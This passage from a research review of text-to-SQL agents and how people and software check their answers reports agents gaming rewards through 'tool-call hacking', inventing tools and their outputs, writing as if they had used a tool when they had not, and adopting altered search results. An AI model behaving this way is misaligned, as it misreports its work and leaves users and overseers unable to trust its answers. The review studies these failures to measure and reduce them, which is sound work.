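Asking the agent to compare reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points when the results were correct. Asking it to verify reduced adoption by 4 to 10 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the problem remained under each instruction.

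Reliability labels on the search results did little more. Agents adopted 70.3% of the altered answers when the label was "Low" and they were instructed to consider it, compared with 74.9% for "High" and 75.4% with no label or instruction. Database queries would also be hard to label, because the same reliable database returns both 300 and 380.

### Why rewarding right answers isn't enough

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. In a common method called GRPO, each attempt's score counts relative to the group's average. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the manager's question, and the program gives one point for the right total:

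| What the agent does | Score | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the right query and reports 300 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Runs a wrong query, ignores the result and guesses 300 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Totals by delivery region and reports 380 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Does the same, but says it wasn't sure which region she meant | 0 | −0.5 |

Training rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound answer. It also penalises an honest warning as much as an error stated without one. With enough varied questions, training should discourage guessing, because guesses are rarely right. But the scoring doesn't favour warnings, however many questions the agent sees.

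Agents sometimes succeed by luck. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to count the characters in two files and set a ticket's priority accordingly. It ran the count on the folder's name instead of the files, so it never got the numbers, but it set the priority to 2, which happened to be correct. This run would have earned full marks under a reward based on the final state.

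*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for agents that earn high rewards by making well-formed calls and giving correct answers without depending on what the tools return. Some call the same tool repeatedly, and others write reasoning that wouldn't change if the search results did. Rewarding calls doesn't prevent this, because an agent can make a call and ignore the result.

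Their alternative makes the agent say whether each set of search results helped and cite the passages it used. The training software sometimes replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and rewards the agent if its estimate of their usefulness falls. The trained agent answered 78.0% of questions correctly on one test set and 67.2% on another, as judged by a language model. A comparison agent with the same tools but rewards only for format and final answers scored 67.4% and 61.7%. The replacement test checks whether the agent's verdict on the evidence depends on the passages, but it doesn't check whether the final answer does.

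Ma and colleagues left out code tools, reasoning that their failures are usually visible. But Xu, Ji and colleagues found that agents sometimes ignored Python results, which suggests that code tools need similar attention.

Decorative tool calls are easy to measure with images, because a judge can see what the tool returned. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models that had learned to crop a picture before answering a question about a small object in it. Only 57% of one model's correct answers and 43% of the other's had at least one crop that showed the object. In the rest, the model cropped the wrong area and still answered correctly, perhaps by guessing from the answer options. A third model called a tool in fewer than 10% of its runs, and often wrote as if it had cropped the image when it hadn't.

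CodeV's training adds a reward for useful tool output:

total reward = *a* × (answer score) + *b* × (average tool score).

A judging model is given the question and the tool's output, but not the agent's reasoning, and scores whether the output helps to answer the question. The weight on the answer, *a*, is larger than the weight on this score, *b*, so the answer still matters most. If the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, a right answer would get a reward of 0.8 after a useless crop and 1 after a useful one, so training would favour the useful crop.

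The resulting model made faithful calls about 1.3 to 2 times as often as other models that used tools, with comparable or better accuracy. When the same starting model was rewarded only for accuracy, it increasingly answered without tools. That version averaged 51.2 for reasoning and 67.5 for perception, compared with 54.2 and 69.7 for the full method.

Hou and colleagues tested for nearly the same property they had rewarded in training. Also, a crop that shows the object doesn't prove that the model looked at it. The method would be harder to apply to databases. A judge that checks whether a result is relevant to the question would probably approve a total for northern deliveries, because it looks relevant.

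Training agents with rewards for their final answers teaches them some useful habits. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that this training reduced the harm from cropping tools more reliably than it taught models to correct wrong answers with them. But it can teach bad habits that the score doesn't reflect. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to call a tool in response to superficial features of the prompt. An unnecessary call doesn't always make the answer wrong, so the reward may not discourage it.

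### Training that makes invention more likely

Training a model to reason can make it more likely to invent tools. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests they could fulfil only with a particular tool, such as asking for the current time in a named village, and withheld that tool. An honest model says it can't do this. A model that fails might invent a clock function and its output. In a second version, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

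They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools with and without a written reasoning step before each call. The data and rewards were the same:

| Model | Invention with no tool | Invention or misuse with an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

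Training on maths problems alone, without tools, also raised both rates, so it is unlikely that the model had simply become too used to calling tools. But the model trained with reasoning also learned far more from the tool tasks, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of more successful training.

An instruction not to use tools that weren't provided reduced the rate of invention only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, reduced it to 55.8%. The pairs favoured admitting that a tool was missing and using a tool when one was available, but the score on ordinary tool tasks still fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

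This is a small, old model, and the effect isn't as large in every model. When Qwen3-32B had no tool, turning on its reasoning mode raised the rate at which it made things up only from 5.1% to 8.8%. In Anthropic's tests of missing capabilities, Claude Mythos Preview made things up much less often than Claude Opus 4.6, which also suggests that a more capable model needn't do so more often. The experiments show that reasoning training can have this side effect if developers don't train against it.

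Yang and colleagues found it hard to train models to resist altered search results. They tried several standard methods on three open models. Preference training reduced adoption of wrong results by 1.1 to 4.7 points but slightly lowered accuracy when the results were correct. GRPO, which rewarded right answers whether or not the results were altered, reduced adoption for one model but raised it for the other two. Supervised training on examples of successful resistance didn't consistently reduce adoption, and it lowered all three models' accuracy when the results were correct. Larger training runs might do better.

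### Is disclosing a conflict a better aim?

To decide whether to trust a tool's result, an agent has to work out whether the result or its own belief is wrong. Disclosing the conflict is easier. For example, the agent could say that the search results name Albert II, but that it remembers Laika as the first animal in orbit. The user then knows what the tool returned and why the agent doubts it, and can check another source. Silently correcting the result may give the right answer, but it hides the tool's error from the user.

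The modest results for the "disclose" instruction are weak evidence against this, because Yang and colleagues measured adoption, and an answer that gives the altered value with a clear warning still counts as adopting it. The Qwen models' reasoning also shows that an agent may already have the information it needs to give a warning.

False alarms are a more serious objection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tool results are wrong, and an agent warns about 18 of them but also about 5% of the 980 correct ones. It will issue 67 warnings, 49 of them false, and users may stop reading warnings that are mistaken almost three times in four. A useful warning also has to identify the conflict rather than express vague caution. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it hedged more in its first step, because it could sound doubtful and still follow the misleading evidence.

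Disclosure also comes too late if the agent has already built on the wrong result. Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required looking up a fact and then using it in a calculation. Accuracy was over 98% when the tools returned correct results but fell to 20–26% when the researchers altered the output of both tools. In such a task, the agent should check a result before using it, or stop, especially if nobody will read the answer before another program acts on it.

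Where a person does read the answer, disclosing doubt is the better default when the agent has a specific reason to distrust a tool's result. It should also be possible to train agents to do this, because researchers who alter results know exactly when a warning is due. They can reward warnings in those cases and penalise them when the results are unaltered. The training methods that Yang and colleagues tried targeted right answers or resistance to wrong ones, and didn't directly reward warnings. The status line that reduced fabrication after failed tool calls is encouraging, since it worked by giving the model an explicit place to report a problem.

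For the shop's manager, disclosing conflicts isn't enough, because 380 euros doesn't conflict with anything the agent knows. Even without suspecting an error, the agent can disclose its choices by telling her that it counted orders delivered to the north and left out cancelled ones. She can then object that she meant customers who live in the north.

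## Can people catch a wrong query by reading it or its explanation?

The shop's manager can object to the delivery region only if something on her screen mentions it. The agent could show her the answer alone, the SQL, a back-translation into English, a list of steps, or the rows that went into the total. The three wrong totals would look different in each:

| What she sees | 380 euros (delivery region) | 350 euros (cancelled order included) | 500 euros (order counted twice) |
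|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| The SQL | Visible as `ship_region` | Visible only as a missing condition | Visible only if she knows that an order can have several payments |
| "March spending by customers in the north" | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| A literal list of steps | Visible: "keep orders whose delivery region is north" | Visible only as a missing step | A hint: "match each order with its payments" |
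| The rows in the total | Hidden, unless they include the customer's home region | Visible if they include the status | Visible, because order 3 appears twice |

The smooth paraphrase is the most misleading of these, because it matches her question so well that comparing the two will reassure her.

Checking the rows is a good way to spot duplicates but a poor way to spot a wrong column. The delivery-region query never uses the customers table, so its rows contain no home region, and order 4 looks like any other northern order. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes the same problem with charts, where an AI-made chart is both the output to check and the evidence for checking it. A real table may also have thousands of rows. If a fault affects one row in a hundred, a random sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including an affected row.

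A missing step is easier to spot when the question names it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), researchers took a chatbot's statement that email was the main source of traffic among people aged 45 to 70 and planted an error by deleting the step that selected this age group. A reader who compares the statement with the steps can see that none of them mentions age. The manager's question doesn't mention cancelled orders, so the same comparison won't help her.

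An explanation also has to match the query. A program that translates each SQL clause by fixed rules can ensure a match, but a language model describing its own work can't. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted such a mismatch in a data analysis, where the text described a cleaning step that the code didn't perform.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Most experiments on how people check generated queries used models that are now obsolete, but the experiments' findings about people are still useful.

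*DIY* (Narechania and colleagues, 2021) presents a display for people who don't know SQL. It splits a query into parts, explains each part in English and shows that part's result on a small sample of the data. Participants could change the sample and see the effect, but some struggled to follow the explanations of joins, as Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) report in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*. The DIY study didn't report how often people judged a query correctly.

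Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error*, tested DIY against alternatives by giving 26 people wrong queries from three text-to-SQL models. Participants could edit the SQL directly or get help from DIY's explanations, a diagram of the query, or a chatbot. An extended version, *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), gives success rates of 55% for direct editing, 56% with explanations, 60% with diagrams and 53% with the chatbot. Differences this small could easily be chance. On hard queries, the average success rate was 30%.

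Most participants found DIY's explanations effective for locating a mistake, but half found them useless for fixing it. DIY's menus let people swap one column for another but not add a missing clause. All the queries in this experiment were wrong, and participants knew their job was to repair them, so the success rates don't measure how often people would notice a wrong query among correct ones.

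Later systems let people correct the explanation itself. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) introduced STEPS, which translates each clause of a query into English by fixed rules and lists the clauses in the order the database runs them. The user rewrites a faulty step in English, and the software changes the SQL to match. *SQLucid* (2024) also highlights the relevant columns and shows the intermediate result of each step. In its example, a user asks about the first quarter of 2022 and finds the step "Keep the records where month is January". She changes the months and adds a step for the year.

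Thirty university students tried SQLucid, DIY and MISP, a system that asks multiple-choice questions about the query. Half of them had never used SQL. They had ten minutes with each tool to work through eight questions:

| Tool | First query correct | Final query correct, among completed tasks | Average confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 51% | 56% | 3.79 |
| DIY | 48% | 67% | 5.29 |
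| SQLucid | 48% | 85% | 6.42 |

The STEPS experiment, with 24 participants, gave almost the same result: 86% for STEPS, 68% for DIY and 57% for MISP.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrong queries people fixed. Suppose that correct queries stayed correct and that the completed tasks were typical. Then SQLucid's users fixed

(85 − 48) / (100 − 48) = 71%

of the queries that started out wrong, compared with 37% for DIY and 10% for MISP. The true rates are probably lower. People skipped some tasks, and if those were the harder ones, the first query was more often correct among the tasks they completed. Even with the best tool, they accepted a wrong query in 15% of the tasks they completed.

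Readers can miss some errors even when the explanation is clear. SQLucid's first author tried it on 100 questions and got 89 right. One failure was a search for people whose citizenship was "French" in a database that records it as "France". The step reads well in English, so a reader would notice the problem only from the stored values or an unexpectedly empty result.

### How well do people who know SQL do?

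Ipeirotis and Zheng recruited 20 people who knew SQL and gave each of them 12 questions from BIRD. Half wrote their queries by hand. The others used a commercial GPT-4o interface that showed the SQL it generated and let them edit it. The interface reduced the time per question by 31%, but its users got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With ten people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. It shrinks from 18 points to 14 if one participant, whose system kept timing out, is excluded.

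Of the 120 answers from the interface's users, 34 were plausible but wrong. People who wrote their own SQL submitted 26 such answers. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten interface users submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams, and got 39 instead of 21. The study didn't record the model's first query, so it's unclear which errors people overlooked and which they introduced.

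The most recent experiment, *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Sixteen people, from beginners to experts, tried to repair complicated queries that they knew were wrong. With ChatGPT's help, they completed 32 of 43 attempts, and 23 of those repairs were correct. When asked comprehension questions after some of these tasks, they answered only 14 of 24 correctly.

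GPT-5.4 working alone repaired the same queries with 90% to 100% accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who had 20 minutes per task and often didn't want the model to take over, with some asking only for a hint. In 33 of the 60 prompts that involved SQL, they gave the model neither the task description nor the schema. But the result suggests that a current model needs little help repairing a query when the request is exact and someone has established that the query is wrong.

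So noticing the mistake is harder for the manager than correcting it. Once she notices that the query uses the delivery region, she can say "I meant where the customers live", and the agent can rewrite the query.

### Does checking require the skill that the tool replaced?

The manager asked an agent because she can't write SQL, so the tool helps her very little if she has to read SQL before she can trust the answer. Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants could read SQL and still submitted many wrong answers.

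The usual reply is that recognising a wrong step is easier than writing a correct query, and SQLucid's results support this. People who had never used SQL got an average of 5.4 of the eight questions right, and experts got 5.9, a difference that could be chance. There were only five experts, but the beginners got far fewer questions right with the other two tools, so the explanations evidently helped them.

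*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) gives more mixed evidence. Its 22 participants worked at a software company and had experience with data, but more than half had modest programming skills at best. They checked analyses that OpenAI's Code Interpreter had written in Python. Some who didn't know Python could still follow the code by relating its steps to SQL or other tools they knew. Participants usually began by checking what the AI had done, then turned to the data when something looked wrong. One analysis was supposed to list the top-rated Nivea products but left out those listed under "Nivea Men". A participant caught this by looking through the original table.

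The participants made 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses. The published record shows that they noticed no problem in 11 of those 39, even though they had been warned in a practice task to expect errors. They often found errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In one case, it had stated its incorrect assumption that a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year.

The reply therefore holds for only some errors. The manager knows better than a SQL expert whether "northern customers" means people who live in the north, so she can judge a step that filters by delivery region. She is much less likely to notice that matching orders with payments will count some orders twice, so software or a colleague who knows the database has to catch that error.

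The experiments with step-by-step explanations also made the user's part of the job look easier than it is, because they gave participants a written description of what to find. People with their own questions may not have decided exactly what they mean. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) tested a display that groups possible queries by their results and uses yes-or-no questions to narrow them down. Four of its 12 participants, all familiar with SQL, said they hadn't noticed that a question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One realised that films "lasting two hours" could mean exactly two hours or longer. But participants found it hard to explain how the alternatives differed when the difference came from a subtle filter or a long chain of joins.

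A simple version of this would suit the manager. The agent could tell her that northern customers spent 300 euros, or 350 with cancelled orders, and that orders delivered to the north came to 380. She could choose between these without knowing SQL, and the list would draw her attention to cancelled orders, which an explanation of a single query would not do. This works only if the list includes the interpretation she intended.

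### Do explanations make people too confident?

Ipeirotis and Zheng point out that researchers still need to compare how often people catch planted errors when the SQL is visible and when it is hidden. Without that comparison, researchers have only indirect evidence on whether visible code makes people trust wrong answers.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers trusted an AI code reviewer more when it gave full explanations than when it gave none. Higher trust is an improvement only if the reviewer deserves it, which a trust score doesn't measure. Two of the analysts who checked Code Interpreter's work show how an explanation can mislead. One doubted a faulty result, but decided it looked more or less correct after comparing it with the explanation and code. Another used the explanation to work out what the result should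 look like, then accepted the result because it matched. An explanation and a result that come from the same mistake will usually agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Looking at the data instead isn't always reliable. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that earlier studies found that checking by eye can work but can also make people overconfident in wrong results.

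SQLucid's figures are more encouraging, because the tools that made people more confident also made them more accurate. In a second experiment, eight people used SQLucid with and without its highlighting and intermediate results. Accuracy was 84.3% with both features and 81.6% with neither, a small difference for so few people. But confidence varied significantly between versions and was highest with both features. Some of the extra confidence may have come from having more to look at.

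Satisfaction was also a poor guide to whether an individual answer was right in Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment, which produced usable recordings of four people who used the AI interface. Of the 23 tasks in which one of them said something positive, such as "looks good", 10 ended in a wrong answer. Confusion was more informative, since tasks in which they sounded confused ended correctly 31% of the time, compared with 67% for the other tasks. With only four people these percentages are rough, but users should probably take their confusion more seriously than their satisfaction.

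The agent should still show the SQL, because it is the best evidence for people who can read it. For everyone else, the agent should state its main choices next to the answer, in words that keep the query's distinctions, such as "delivery region".

### Rare errors and long chains of queries

These experiments also showed people far more errors than a good agent makes. About half of SQLucid's first queries were wrong, and the studies by Ning and colleagues and by Sullivan and colleagues used only wrong queries. Suppose instead that an agent gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. If users spend two minutes checking each answer and catch 70% of the errors, they will spend 33 hours finding 35 errors and miss the other 15. That is almost an hour per error found, and most people would probably stop checking carefully long before the end.

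The experiments also didn't test an agent that runs dozens of queries to produce one answer. The study of Code Interpreter came closest, since an analysis could have several steps, but participants checked one response at a time and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

Even under generous assumptions, reading every query is slow and misses errors. Suppose an answer depends on 30 queries, and each has an independent 2% chance of a silent error. 45% of answers will depend on at least one wrong query. If a user reads all 30 queries and catches 70% of the errors, about 17% of answers will still have at least one. At two minutes per query, she will also spend an hour on each answer. In practice the queries aren't independent, because an agent often uses one result to decide what to ask next, so she may have to understand the first nineteen queries to judge the twentieth.

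## Can software catch a wrong query before its answer is used?

Software can check thirty queries in less time than a person takes to read one. But software, like a human reader, needs some evidence of what the user meant, and most automatic checks have little of it.

Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared several signals of whether a query is correct, testing them all on the same queries. GPT-4o-mini answered 800 questions from BIRD, and 45% of its queries returned the reference result. Richardson measured how often each signal scored a right query higher than a wrong one, which guessing would do half the time.

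| Signal | Right query scores higher |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 50% |
| Several attempts return the same result | 61% |
| The model gave its own query a high probability | 67% |
| Several attempts produce the same SQL text | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the query right | 72% |
| GPT-4o judges it right | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges it right | 78% |
| GPT-4o and Claude, combined | 82% |

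An old model wrote these queries. Many of BIRD's reference answers are also wrong, which probably pulls every figure towards 50%. The ranking is still a useful guide to the checks below.

### Running the query

The easiest check is to run the query, but Hong and colleagues found that only about 3% of wrong queries return an error. Fixed rules catch somewhat more. For example, if a query looks for enrolments with the status "Complete" but the column only contains "Completed", a program can flag the mismatch by looking up each of the query's values in the database, without using the question. With rules of this kind, Hong and colleagues caught 6.5% of GPT-4o's wrong queries for BIRD and raised no false alarms.

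Shen and colleagues found that about 26% of the errors in their BIRD queries could be recognised without knowing the question the query was meant to answer. These included sorting numbers stored as text and joining unrelated id columns. Rules that check for such errors can catch a smaller share of the errors made by better models. By their counts, that share for MAC-SQL was 24% with GPT-3.5 and 17% with GPT-4o.

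Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited the checks in their own company's data product. One rule flags a join if the two columns have too few values in common. Another flags stand-in codes, such as −1 for "unknown", that a sum would treat as real amounts. The shop's delivery-region query would pass both rules. So would the join that counts order 3 twice, because every payment belongs to a real order. A rule to catch the double count would have to check for repeated order numbers before the amounts are added up.

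An empty result can signal an error, but sometimes there is nothing to find. Shen and colleagues tested a repair method that rewrote only queries that failed, returned nothing or returned only empty values. It fixed 75 of 690 wrong queries and broke 4 correct ones. Methods that asked the model to reconsider every query fixed 137 to 161 but broke 47 to 55.

### Asking a model to judge the query

A judging model reads the question, the schema and the query, and decides whether they match. Liu and colleagues tested six models this way on NL2SQL-BUGs in 2025, and the models were right 75.16% of the time on average. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 76.81% but made different mistakes. GPT-4o flagged 85% of the wrong queries and passed 68.5% of the right ones, while Gemini flagged 67% and passed 86%.

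The models also had to name the type of error in each wrong query. These are some of the results:

| Type of error | GPT-4o named it | Range for the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sorting direction | 83% | 58–83% |
| Missing condition that the question states | 67% | 36–71% |
| Join on the wrong columns | 58% | 24–58% |
| Wrong value | 49% | 34–49% |
| Wrong column | 33% | 19–33% |
| Missing condition that the question only implies | 14% | 0–14% |
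| Missing or unneeded DISTINCT | 7% | 0–7% |
| Wrong type of join | 0% | 0% |

These figures understate how often the models noticed a problem, since a model can rightly flag a query but give the wrong reason. The models did well when the question stated what the query lacked. The shop's errors are near the bottom of the table. Using the delivery region is a wrong-column error, and forgetting the cancelled order is a missing condition that the question only implies.

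An accuracy of 75% is also less useful than it sounds. Assume, for illustration, that an agent writes 1,600 queries and a quarter of them are wrong. Assume also that a checker is right three times in four, both about wrong queries and about right ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Right queries | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Total | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

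Half of the checker's alarms are false, and a tenth of the answers it passes are wrong. If the agent improved until only 80 of its queries were wrong, the same checker would raise 440 alarms, 380 of them false. The checker therefore has to improve along with the agent, or people will learn to ignore the alarms.

The judge is also less reliable when the model it judges is stronger. In Richardson's tests, GPT-4o-mini ranked right queries above wrong ones 72% of the time when it judged its own work, but 68% of the time when it judged the stronger GPT-4.1-mini. Today's models should be much better judges, but the errors left in their queries are also harder to spot.

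### Letting the model correct itself

Many systems also ask a model to fix queries that look wrong. Hong and colleagues applied one such method to queries from OpenSearch-SQL, a fairly strong system, and it lowered their accuracy on the BIRD benchmark from 71.38% to 61.28%. The same method raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's queries from 55.87% to 58.21%. A model told to correct a query tends to change it even if nothing is wrong, and a stronger system produces more correct queries that can be broken this way.

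The detector ErrorLLM separates finding errors from fixing them. Its developers trained a small model to recognise twelve types of error, using real mistakes and queries they had damaged on purpose. It flagged 76% of GPT-4o's wrong queries, and 80% of its flags were right. GPT-4o then repaired the flagged queries, which raised accuracy to 66.23%.

False alarms did a lot of damage even here. The published figures imply that the repairs fixed about 278 wrong queries but broke about 119 of the 128 correct ones that ErrorLLM had flagged by mistake. On OpenSearch-SQL's queries, accuracy rose by less than one point.

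At those rates, automatically repairing the 600 flagged queries in the example would fix 162 and break 279. An agent with a checker that weak would do better to keep the original query and warn the user.

Having the same model review its own query also does little to show whether the result can be trusted. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review and revise its queries once. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, but the model's stated confidence was at least 90% for 99% of the revised queries.

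### Comparing several attempts

Another check has the agent answer the same question several times, run every query and compare the results. This works if correct queries return the same result and wrong ones return different results from each other. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.954 between the share of attempts that agree and accuracy on BIRD. This figure and Richardson's 61% seem hard to reconcile, probably because they measure different things. Accuracy can rise steadily with agreement across groups of answers even if agreement is a poor way to tell individual right answers from wrong ones.

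Venkat and Anjali tested agreement by having a newer model, GPT-5.1, answer each question five times. Their company's original score combined agreement with a checklist, and the system using it withheld 49.0% of the right answers on Spider. They replaced the score with a simpler rule, which they set before collecting any Spider answers. If at least four of the five results agree and no other check finds a problem, the user sees the answer. If three agree, the user sees it with a warning, and if fewer agree, the system withholds it.

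The new rule withheld only 8.8% of the right answers. Of the answers it showed without a warning, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 7.4% of all answers. This is a worthwhile improvement, but more than half of the original error rate remains. These figures are approximate because a language model judged which answers were right.

Agreement among a model's queries becomes less informative as models become more consistent, because a consistent model often gives the same answer even when it is wrong. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had a model trained for SQL write 20 queries for each of 500 questions from the Spider benchmark. For 465 of the questions, all 20 queries returned the same result.

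Several attempts at a query can agree and still be wrong, because their errors can be correlated. In the shop example, all five attempts may use the delivery region, because that column is in the orders table and has an obvious name. They will then all return 380 euros. A different model that reads the same schema may choose the same column. Its agreement would not confirm the answer, because both models would have made the same guess from the same misleading evidence.

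Venkat and Anjali illustrate how far off such a guess can be. Someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical, and the query counts the rows that name the state in the location column. It returns 2 instead of the correct 213. Nearly any model would choose that column, but staff stopped filling it in years ago, and the state now appears only at the start of each site's code.

A model from another company adds some information. Adding one answer per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved Venkat and Anjali's ranking of right and wrong answers on Spider. In Richardson's study, GPT-4o's and Claude's scores as judges had a correlation of only 0.43. He takes this as evidence that they make different errors, but the correlation doesn't show how often both accept the same wrong query.

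The difference matters a great deal when checks are combined. Suppose the example had a second checker, as accurate as the first. If its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, only 25 of the 700 queries that passed both checks would be wrong. If it always gave the same verdict as the first, 100 of the 1,000 that passed would be wrong, as before. Real pairs fall somewhere in between. Two independent checkers would also flag more right queries, 525 instead of 300.

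### Translating the query back automatically

Early interfaces translated the query back into everyday language so that users could compare it with their question, and software can now make that comparison for them. One model translates the SQL into English, and another compares the translation with the user's question. The first model must not see the question, because it might simply restate the question instead of translating the SQL.

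Software is likely to miss the same errors here as the manager. A literal translation of the query shows the delivery region, but a smooth one hides it. With either translation, the comparison is unlikely to catch a missing condition about cancelled orders or a join that repeats order 3.

Automatic back-translation turns the SQL query into English, then has a model compare that English version with the original question. This is close to having a model judge the SQL directly, so it probably has similar weaknesses. Translating the query with fixed rules is safer than using a model, but the comparison still depends on how a model interprets the question.

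### Testing against known totals

A company often knows some totals already. Suppose the shop's accountant has recorded 380 euros of sales in March, excluding cancelled orders. Software can run the agent's query for both regions and check whether the results add up to that figure:

| Query | North | South | Sum | Matches the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 300 | 80 | 380 | yes |
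| Uses the delivery region | 380 | 0 | 380 | yes |
| Includes the cancelled order | 350 | 80 | 430 | no |
| Counts order 3 twice | 500 | 80 | 580 | no |

The test catches the two errors that back-translation is likely to miss. It doesn't catch the wrong region, because dividing the same orders among regions differently doesn't change their sum. To catch that too, the software could run the query for an earlier month and compare the result with what the company knows northern customers spent. Even then, it would catch the error only if an order had crossed regions that month.

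Known totals have to be kept up to date, and they have to use the same definitions as the query. If the accountant records sales by payment date and the query uses the order date, the check will raise false alarms at the end of every month. Many questions also have no known total to check the answer against.

When the totals are available, though, they add information the agent didn't have when it wrote the query. So do lookups of stored values and a written definition of "spending" from someone who knows the business. When the same model tries again, reviews its own work or translates the query back into plain language, it mostly repeats the same reading of the question. A different model is partly independent, but it still relies on the same schema.

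Richardson's results suggest that definitions help a judge tell right queries from wrong ones. A judge that saw only the question and the query ranked right queries above wrong ones 69% of the time. Adding the schema made no difference, but adding BIRD's hints, which explain terms and rules, raised the figure to 72%.

### Declining to answer

Most of these checks produce a score, and someone has to decide how low it must be before the agent declines to answer. PRECISE refused questions by a fixed rule. Newer systems usually set this threshold by testing the agent on questions with known answers.

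Researchers have not settled which score to use. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, concludes that the probabilities a model assigns to its own words are generally better calibrated than agreement, meaning closer to the true chance of being right. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites a finding that rescaling these probabilities works better than asking the model to check itself. But Richardson found the probabilities no better than agreement for ranking queries. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained to choose tables gave probabilities close to 1 whether it was right or wrong.

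Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee about errors, based on a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose a company has *n* questions with known answers and wants the chance of giving a wrong answer to be at most α. In the version that Liu, Qiao and colleagues studied, the software chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 254 questions and a limit of 10%, the system may answer at most 24 of them wrongly. This guarantees that, on average over new questions, the chance that the system answers and is wrong is at most 10%.

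That guarantee is weaker than it sounds because refusals count as harmless. A system that answers only half of its questions can get a fifth of those answers wrong and still meet the limit. The guarantee also holds only if the new questions come from the same mix as the old ones, a condition called exchangeability, so a threshold set on sales questions carries no guarantee for questions from the finance department.

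The known answers used to set a threshold must be right, too. Liu, Qiao and colleagues set thresholds for a 10% error limit in the usual way, counting a query as right if its result matched the reference on one database. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two models, they found error rates of 20.0% and 17.2%. Even among answers that matched the reference on every one of many test databases, the experts rejected 17.7% and 15.1%.

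Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers only the choice of tables and columns. As a model lists the tables it needs, small classifiers use its internal activity to predict when it is about to name a wrong one. The system can then stop or ask the user. With the settings Chen and colleagues used, the guaranteed reliability in detecting these errors is at least 80% if exchangeability holds.

In practice the method did much better than that. When the model had to answer every BIRD question, it chose exactly the right tables for 79.70% of them. When it could abstain, it did so for 98.89% of the questions it answered. It declined about 32% of all questions, and 12.77% of all questions were ones it declined but would have got right.

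When people supplied the right table or column instead, about 65% of the final queries were correct. Even a perfect choice of tables and columns would have given only 66%, so about a third of the queries failed for other reasons. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which sellers of closed models don't provide.

Agents can learn to recognise their typical errors on a particular company's data. Richardson trained a small classifier on labelled queries, aiming for at most 20% of the answers given to be wrong. The classifier allowed answers to 21% of questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o as a judge and 1% for agreement. But when Richardson tested trained checkers on databases they hadn't seen, the checkers ranked right queries above wrong ones only about 66% of the time, down from 77–80%, so a company would have to label its own examples.

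Whether it is worth checking queries depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Ordinary accuracy scores give zero for both refusals and wrong answers, so a system loses nothing by guessing. *TrustSQL* (2024), a test of reliability, subtracts points for wrong answers. One of the methods it examines writes five queries and answers only if all five agree.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *c* points. In the example with 1,600 queries, answering everything scores 1,200 − 400*c*. Withholding whatever the checker flags scores 900 − 100*c*. The two scores are equal when *c* is 1. If a wrong answer loses five points, answering everything scores −800 and withholding flagged answers scores 400.

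With that penalty, the agent should answer only when its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), or 83%. A manager who wants a rough figure for March sales might accept a much lower chance, while an accountant preparing a tax return would want a higher one.

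## Does delegation leave a record that an overseer can check?

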